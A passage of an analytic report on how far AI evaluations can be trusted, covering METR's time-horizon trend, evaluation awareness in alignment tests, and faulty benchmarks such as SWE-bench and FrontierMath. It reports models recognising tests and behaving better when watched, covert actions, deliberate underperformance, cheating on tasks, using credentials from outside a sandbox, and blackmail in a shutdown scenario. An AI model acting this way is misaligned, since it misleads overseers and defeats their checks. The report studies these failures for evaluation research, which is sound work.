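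By November there was reason to think the trend had already steepened at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On the company's own index of benchmarks, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate.

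The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. In his view, adding models that Anthropic had not released ruled out that reading. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much".

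METR's finding doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of the trend, since OpenAI may not have sped up in the same way. But suppose it had, and horizons began doubling every two months instead of every four in October 2025. By June 2026, the newest model's horizon would have been four times what the old trend predicted. METR could not have ruled out a horizon that long from its three figures, and a prior based on the old trend would have made it seem less likely.

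### Why a trend can survive a wrong level

If horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms rise in a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = starting level + months / doubling time

If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. That would raise the starting level by one doubling and leave the doubling time unchanged. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about 13 months.

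In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how errors in the human task times affect the results. METR treats each human time as exactly known, though it may come from a few successful attempts or from a guess. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14 per cent. Including people who had tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because counting only successful attempts makes a task look quicker than it is. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

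An error can change the slope if it grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which METR's public data cannot confirm or rule out. Suppose the engineers timed were 1.5 times as fast for every tenfold increase in task length. A tenfold increase in a model's recorded horizon would then be a 15-fold increase by the standard of one consistent engineer, and a recorded doubling time of four months would mean a true one of about 3.4 months.

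The January revision did change the slope. It lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones', so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new figure is within the old estimate's interval, but the change is twice the largest that ErnestScribbler found by varying the human times. The choice of tasks therefore seems a greater threat to the trend estimate than errors in the human times.

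Nguyen and Fithian questioned another assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. They reanalysed 26 models with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. They used a flexible curve called a spline to model how difficulty depends on human time, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

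This changed the horizons of several GPT-4-era models, moving some horizons outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models, the new and old curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast models have improved, even where its values in minutes are wrong.

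METR (2026) had acknowledged the problem in a January note on the measure's limits. It said that some kind of spline would be better, and that it had kept the simpler curve partly to keep the method easy to understand. When METR later tried splines, they did no better than the simple curve. Nguyen and Fithian, who used one spline for all the models, say this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each model.

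Extending the trend line is still risky. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they see no reason why tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours should follow the same relation between time and difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data. The curves match the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

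### The critics, and a second kind of task

Some critics object that the suite measures the wrong thing, however well METR analyses the results. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the people timed on them were a small, biased sample of METR's peers. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, none requires working with other agents, and few punish mistakes or limit resources.

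His point about the sample counts more against the level than against the trend, because the doubling time changed so little in ErnestScribbler's tests. The unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem for the trend, since models could be improving faster at work that a program can mark than at other work. METR had answered this kind of criticism by comparing trends across several other benchmarks and fields. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin says that those benchmarks have many of the same faults, including guesses at how long tasks take people, and that companies tune their models for all of them. Such shared faults would limit what agreement between the benchmarks can show, as shared equipment did for OPERA and ICARUS.

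Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50 per cent standard because an assistant that fails half the time is not reliable. He adds that a task suite that looks exhausted at 50 per cent still has plenty of room at 80 or 95. That is true of the tasks, but METR's present method can't fully use that room. It fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers for each model, so the 80 per cent horizon is not measured entirely separately from the 50 per cent one. If a model starts passing a few very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80 per cent horizon can fall even though the model has improved.

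The strongest challenge comes from records of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own researchers' use of AI. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes in Google's. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam says an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, which would explain some of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four.

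Naam also says that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than METR's chart implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check of this claim. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we assume typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, we can fit METR's curve to each month's two success rates.

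| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

At 50 per cent success, the level is far below METR's, but the growth is close to the four-month doubling on its chart. At 80 per cent, as Naam says, the level hardly grows. The 80 per cent figures are much less secure, because they extrapolate from tasks of at least two hours down to a quarter of an hour. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. But if the 80 per cent figures are even roughly right, the trend depends on how much reliability a user needs, and a single doubling time can't describe it.

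METR updated its time horizon measurement on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced new robustness checks and diagnostics. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

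Models did worse where success required judgement. In one task they designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The best recent models had nevertheless improved at designing tests, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

Human marking removes some of the loopholes in automatic scoring, but it makes the result depend on the markers' judgement. The grades it produces, such as "borderline above the bar", have no natural unit, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

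## Alignment tests that the model recognises, and a verdict withheld

METR's time horizons measure what an AI model can do, whereas alignment evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, particularly whether it deceives people, sabotages work or resists its developers' control. Testers usually put the model in an invented situation and record what it does. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes a test in which the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to switch it off is hiding an affair. The testers watch for whether it attempts blackmail.

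The result is useful only if the model would behave the same way in a real office. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". OPERA had no equivalent problem, because timing a neutrino does not change its speed.

### How awareness changes behaviour

A model might both behave well and suspect that it is being tested without one causing the other. To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, researchers have changed the model's awareness while keeping the test the same.

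OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents a joint study with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. A model schemes when it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to follow rules against covert actions such as lying and withholding information. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the training made such remarks more explicit. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and fell when they added them. Some of the roughly thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear in real use, where a model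 has less reason to suspect a test.

Anthropic tried a more direct method on the blackmail test and published the results in July 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never blackmailed the executive, but before it answered, patterns inside its network that represented "fake" and "invented" became active. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Suppression can disturb a model in other ways too, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the model had clearly avoided blackmail at least partly because it treated the scene as staged.

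Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they see no real consequences. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised the test can't tell whether the result is too favourable or too harsh.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

In January 2026 Anthropic asked Apollo to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Apollo's account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document on capabilities and safety that accompanied the model. Apollo received an early version on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently said that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant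 time, so it gave no formal assessment. According to its account, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6". Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo first had access.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 pre-release assessments between August 2024 and July 2026. Apollo declined to give a verdict in only one of them, the assessment of Opus 4.6.

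The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar doubts about its own tests of Opus 4.6 but still reported a finding. It spent three working days checking whether an early version would sabotage AI safety research, and found no instances. It also measured awareness in several ways and compared the results with two earlier Claude models.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
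| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation from a pair of conversations, when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identifies a single conversation as an evaluation, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less often than its predecessors but was better at recognising them. A tester who counted only the remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. A model could raise the figure in the last row by suspecting every conversation, but that would not help it tell which of two conversations was a test. The institute warned that the model might behave differently in a real situation, or might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught.

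Anthropic relied mostly on its own evidence. It reviewed the training data and reports from people who had used the model before release. It also had another Claude model conduct and score about 2,400 investigations, using some 770 starting instructions three times each. To estimate the effect of test awareness, it suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and reran some of the tests. It concluded that awareness might have modestly reduced concerning behaviour. Anthropic believed that even if Opus 4.6 were far less aware, it would behave only slightly worse than the tests had shown, and much better than the older Claude Opus 4.1. This directly answers Apollo's doubt, but only for the kind of awareness that Anthropic's tools could find and suppress.

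One criticism of Anthropic is that it gave Apollo's missing verdict too little prominence, with about half a page in a document more than 200 pages long and no mention in the abstract. If an experienced outside evaluator could not get a usable result, the same problem might affect Anthropic's own tests. In Anthropic's defence, it printed a statement that Apollo had endorsed, called the engagement inconclusive and gave evaluation awareness its own section. A stronger criticism is that Anthropic released the model without waiting, after Apollo had said what it would need to reach a verdict.

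Apollo had good reason not to call the result reassuring. Many readers would have taken "Apollo found no egregious misalignment" as an endorsement, however many caveats followed. Withholding a verdict can deprive readers of information, but they lost little here because Apollo's statement included the preliminary finding and the reason for distrusting it. The institute's approach was also reasonable, since it reported on one narrow question and listed the limits of its answer.

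Evaluators can still reach some verdicts when a model recognises a test. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model named Apollo in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but it still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed. If suspicion usually improves a model's behaviour, bad behaviour from a suspicious model is still a warning, though good behaviour is much harder to interpret.

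### The value of a clean result

How much a clean result, one in which the test finds no misalignment, should reassure us depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it detects misalignment if it is there. Suppose that the test never gives a false alarm. An aligned model then always passes, and a misaligned one passes with probability 1 − sensitivity. Bayes' theorem becomes

odds of misalignment after a clean result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity)

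Suppose a model has a 5 per cent prior chance of serious misalignment, or odds of 1 to 19. If the test catches 90 per cent of seriously misaligned models, a sensitivity of 0.9, a clean result lowers the odds to 1 to 190, a probability of about 0.5 per cent. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the probability falls only to about 3.6 per cent. The prior and the sensitivities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

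Now suppose the tester doesn't know whether the model can see through the test. The sensitivity is 0 if it can and 0.9 if it can't, and the two are equally likely. On average a misaligned model passes 55 per cent of the time, so one clean result leaves a 2.8 per cent chance of misalignment. Running more tests doesn't help if the model can see through all of them.

| Clean results in a row | Sensitivity known to be 0.9 | Sensitivity known to be 0.3 | 0.9 or 0, the same for every test | 0.9 or 0, separately for each test |
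|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.15% | 2.6% | 0.01% |

When the same doubt applies to every test, the probability of misalignment never falls below about 2.6 per cent. Clean results can rule out only a misaligned model that the tests would catch, and half of the original 5 per cent is the chance of one that recognises them all. Ten runs of a weak test with a known sensitivity are therefore much more reassuring than ten runs of a strong test that the model may recognise, provided each run has an independent chance of detecting the problem. The last column shows why it helps to use tests that would fail for different reasons.

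Clean results also can't show that the test works. Most models in this example are aligned, so a working test gives a clean result 95.5 per cent of the time, and a blind test always gives one. One clean result lowers the probability that the test works from 50 to 49 per cent, and further ones barely change it. A tester who trusts the test more because of its clean results makes the same mistake as the driver who trusts her fuel gauge because its readings match each other.

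A test can still catch a misaligned model that recognises many of the scenarios, because which scenarios it recognises matters more than how many. Suppose the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 1 in 100 of the scenarios it thinks are real. If it recognises 45.5 per cent of scenarios at random, as Opus 4.6 did with single conversations when asked, then 770 different scenarios have a 98.5 per cent chance of catching it at least once. But the test fails if the model recognises exactly the scenarios in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. That is quite possible, because scenarios that offer a strong temptation are often contrived.

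Separately, Anthropic acknowledges that its audit is certain to miss some very rare failures. Even if none of its 2,400 investigations had shown a particular behaviour, the true rate of that behaviour could have been as high as about 1 in 800, at 95 per cent confidence. Investigations that repeat the same starting instruction are probably not independent, which would make the upper limit higher.

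### Estimating sensitivity with planted faults

To measure a test's sensitivity, testers need models they know are misaligned. Researchers therefore train faults into models and check whether the tests find them, much as LIGO planted a false signal in its own data.

In one such exercise, some dangerously misaligned models scored similarly to models that were merely unreliable. The automatic scores weren't enough to tell them apart, so Anthropic also needed people to review the results. Anthropic cites a paper on the exercise by Treutlein and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A saboteur that hides is presumably harder to catch.

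A test that mistakes unreliable models for misaligned ones raises false alarms, and the calculation above assumed there were none. If the test has a sensitivity of 0.9 but also flags a fifth of aligned models, a clean result would still be reassuring, leaving a 0.7 per cent chance of misalignment instead of 0.5. An alarm would mean much less, because only 19 per cent of flagged models would be misaligned. Developers might learn to ignore alarms if they had no one to examine each one.

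Tests that look inside the network may be harder for a model to pass by behaving well. The Insider reports that Anthropic's researchers used their new method on a model they had trained to sabotage code. Patterns for "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" became active even when the model was answering ordinary requests. That is encouraging, but detecting one model gives little indication of how many others the method would miss.

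A clean result is more reassuring when the test has already caught more planted faults. If we begin with no idea of the test's sensitivity and it catches all three models with planted faults, our average estimate of its sensitivity is 0.8, and a later clean result leaves a 1.0 per cent chance of misalignment. If it catches ten out of ten, the estimate is 0.92 and the chance is about 0.4 per cent. But these figures assume that planted faults are as easy to detect as natural ones. If there is only an even chance that this is true, and the test would otherwise miss every natural fault, a clean result leaves about a 2.6 per cent chance of misalignment even after the test has caught a thousand models with planted faults.

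Some evidence suggests that planted faults are easier to find. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes how hard it was to make a model consistently or subtly misaligned. Models trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted it when pressed. In another experiment, researchers used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then needed further intensive training to stop it from confessing. Anthropic takes this as evidence that small departures from its normal training are unlikely to produce a model with well-hidden aims, which is a reason to lower the prior for such aims. But it also means that many of the planted models were easy to catch, so catching them may overstate a test's sensitivity to a fault that had stayed hidden through training. Most of the models in these experiments were also less capable than Opus 4.6.

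The same report explained why Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe by sabotage. Anthropic argued that the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.

METR assessed this case in March 2026, with access to an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low, but marks as "Uncertain" the claim that the model could not have hidden dangerous goals. METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment tests. It expected models to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, and thought researchers could learn little from the tests without studying more closely how that recognition affected behaviour.

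METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the alignment tests had not caught. It had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in quite the same way. Faults found by outsiders can be used to make a rough estimate of the tests' sensitivity. If outsiders found ten faults without knowing what the developer had found, and the developer's tests had caught six of them, the estimate would be 0.6. METR made no such calculation, and a serious hidden aim might be harder to detect than cheating. But the missed faults show that the tests overlook some misbehaviour, and METR thought there might be others like them.

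METR became more confident partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In the example, if serious misalignment had an even chance of showing itself in that time, its probability would fall from 2.8 to 1.4 per cent. Real use is valuable evidence because the model's actions have real consequences, so testers don't have to make a scenario convincing. But most of this evidence comes after the release decision. It also can't rule out a misaligned model that behaves well to avoid discovery. The *Sabotage Risk Report* accepts that a model could in principle do this for months after release, though it considers this very unlikely.

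### Awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

In a system card later in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also said in its 2026 Risk Report that models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed. It admitted in the report that its ways of measuring awareness were imperfect.

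On 9 November Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It said it also drew on monitoring during training, records of internal use, outside testing and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed.

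Three days after the announcement, cheema (2026) criticised omissions in the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript and an AI judge scored it for awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

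So the 43 per cent is the share of tests that the model recognised and, as a result, behaved differently in, not of all the tests it recognised. For those tests, cheema argues, the card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

The missing information could greatly change the estimated rate of misbehaviour. Suppose an audit finds serious misbehaviour in 1 per cent of transcripts, all of them among the 57 per cent that awareness did not affect. If the model would have misbehaved at the same rate in the others, its rate without awareness would be 1.8 per cent. If it would have misbehaved in all of the others, the rate would be 44 per cent. METR lacked similar information when it had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

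An outside experiment suggests that the effect may be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7 per cent. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The 34 per cent may also understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, because the model could have recognised some of the tests without being told.

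Awareness can't explain all of the recent improvement, though. Help Net Security also gives results from more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent. Greater awareness could plausibly explain the lower rate for Mythos 5.2, but Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1. Unless Opus 5.5 was much better at recognising this particular test, something else must have made it behave better.

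Anthropic had estimated the effect of awareness for Opus 4.6 by suppressing that awareness and repeating the tests, so cheema's request seems practical. Such an estimate would depend on how well the suppression worked, but readers would learn more from it about the value of a clean result than they do from the 43 per cent figure.

### Apollo's right to report its limits

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that six Apollo specialists will work inside the company. Over four months they will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.

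Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not reward such subversion;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Only the claim about tests depends directly on how a model behaves in an invented scenario. To assess the other claims, Apollo can examine training data, rewards and records of internal use. Even if a model recognises a test, the record of what its training rewarded stays the same. The four kinds of evidence are therefore less likely to fail together than four sets of scenarios.

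The terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow Apollo to publish two reports that include their limitations and any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

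This is a stronger position than METR had in March, when Anthropic could veto its whole review. Anthropic didn't use the veto and required only one change, to the wording of a minor point. But readers can't tell when a review has been vetoed, so the published reviews may look better as a group than the full set would.

The right to report limits also affects what a reader can conclude from a clean result. In the earlier example, a clean result left a 2.8 per cent chance of misalignment when the test was equally likely to work or to be blind. Suppose the test is blind if the company withheld something the assessor needed, and works otherwise. If the assessor can report that something was withheld, the reader stays at 5 per cent. If it can report that it had everything it needed, the reader can go down to 0.5 per cent. If it may report neither, the reader is left at 2.8 per cent in both cases.

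The pilot has many limits, and reporting them doesn't remove them. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. It can also restrict the models and periods that Apollo examines, and withhold material for security reasons or to protect intellectual property. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the pilot but says it falls well short of that pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. Apollo's right to describe missing evidence partly answers their criticism, but it only covers evidence that Apollo knows is missing.

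## Benchmarks with faulty tasks, withdrawn, corrected and rerun

Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model might have recognised the tests. Other tests give misleading results because the marking is wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, checked several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. They found faults in at least a sixth of the tasks in one, about 30 per cent in another and 42 per cent in a third. OpenAI stopped recommending the two it had checked, while Epoch repaired its own and published a second version.

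### How a program marks an answer

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how they are marked. Each task is a problem that the developers of an open-source Python project had already fixed. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees, one to check that the change solves the problem and the other to check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

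The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works equally well. In one task the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task the original fix dealt with three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

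Tests can also be too weak and accept a fix that solves only part of the problem. A grader, meaning whatever marks the answers, can therefore make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity is the probability that it rejects a wrong one.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader compares that answer with the one on file. Wrong answers rarely match by luck, because most answers are large numbers or complicated objects. But if the answer on file is wrong, the grader rejects every correct solution. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models correctly solved it as worded, but their answer, 281,718,171,540, was not the one on file.

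### Tasks the model has seen before

The tasks may also have been in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so their solutions can easily end up in training data by accident. OpenAI first noticed signs of this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added such a parameter, and gave approximately the right version.

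OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

The 31 tasks were an accidental negative control, because a model that had never seen them should have failed nearly all of them. It might have passed a few by correctly guessing what the developers wanted, but 31 passes are hard to explain that way.

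### How the auditors chose their tasks

OpenAI audited the 138 of the 500 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests were too strict about details, and in 26 they checked for features missing from the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults. Three experts had already reviewed every task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

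The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Faulty tests make models fail, so a sample of failures will contain an unusually large share of them. What the audit does establish is a minimum:

82 / 500 = 16.4 per cent

The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If the engineers had reviewed a random sample of 50 of them and found no faults, they could have been 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of the 362, or 21 tasks, were faulty.

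Even if only the minimum of 82 tasks are faulty, the highest possible score is 83.6 per cent, assuming no model can legitimately pass them. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which looks like slowing progress on a scale of 100 but would suggest rapid progress towards a maximum of 83.6, because the gap had shrunk from 8.7 points to 2.7. Contamination could have produced the same rise without any progress, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which happened.

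OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Other organisations were moving to it too, including the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which adopted it for a public dashboard (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. The two counts are 27.4 and 34.1 per cent of the public tasks, and OpenAI gave the share as about 30 per cent.

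Those figures count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, though nobody reviewed them as closely as the flagged ones. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any task the filter flagged. With so few false alarms, the filter seems to have been cautious and probably missed some faulty tasks.

In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an outsider reports auditing the whole set and finding 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two reviews give similar figures, about 23 and 25 per cent, if we leave out tasks whose main fault was a weak test. The outsider reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

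### Epoch's repair of FrontierMath

Epoch AI disclosed its doubts about FrontierMath before it had resolved them. On 11 May 2026 it posted a notice, still up on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were correct and promised new scores after a human review.

The second version came out a month later. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, says earlier human reviews had suggested an error rate of about one in 20. Expert reviewers had evidently missed most of the errors, and AI models had become good enough at mathematics to help find them.

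Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. We would expect this if most of the errors had made the grader reject correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol later scored 100 per cent on the hardest part of the new version, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. That is good evidence that the answer key is now right, since the model had to match every answer in it. It also means this part of the benchmark can no longer separate the best models.

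### Correcting a score for an imperfect grader

If we know how often a grader rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, we can estimate a model's true score without fixing the tasks. The measured score includes both the correct and the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

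true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a model scores 70 per cent on a grader with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.84, the true rate is 0.65 / 0.79, or about 82 per cent. Out of 100 answers, the grader accepts 69 of the 82 correct ones and one of the 18 wrong ones, which makes 70. If the sensitivity were 0.75, the true rate would be 0.65 / 0.70, or about 93 per cent, so a modest disagreement about the grader's sensitivity changes the result by 11 points.

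The raw score can also be too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader overstates low scores and understates high ones. With a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.95, the two errors cancel at a true rate of about 24 per cent. A weak model gives many wrong answers, so it gains more from wrong answers marked correct than it loses from correct answers marked wrong.

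We can apply the formula to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was tested on both versions of FrontierMath. Digital Applied reports that it scored about 35 per cent on the hardest problems in the old version and 72.5 per cent in the new one. Epoch had corrected or removed 19 of the 50 hardest problems. If the old grader rejected every correct answer to those 19, its sensitivity was about 0.6, and a score of 35 per cent implies a true rate of about 59 per cent. The errors could therefore explain roughly two-thirds of the rise. Differences in how the two runs were set up may account for some of the rest, and so may chance, because the new test had only about 40 problems.

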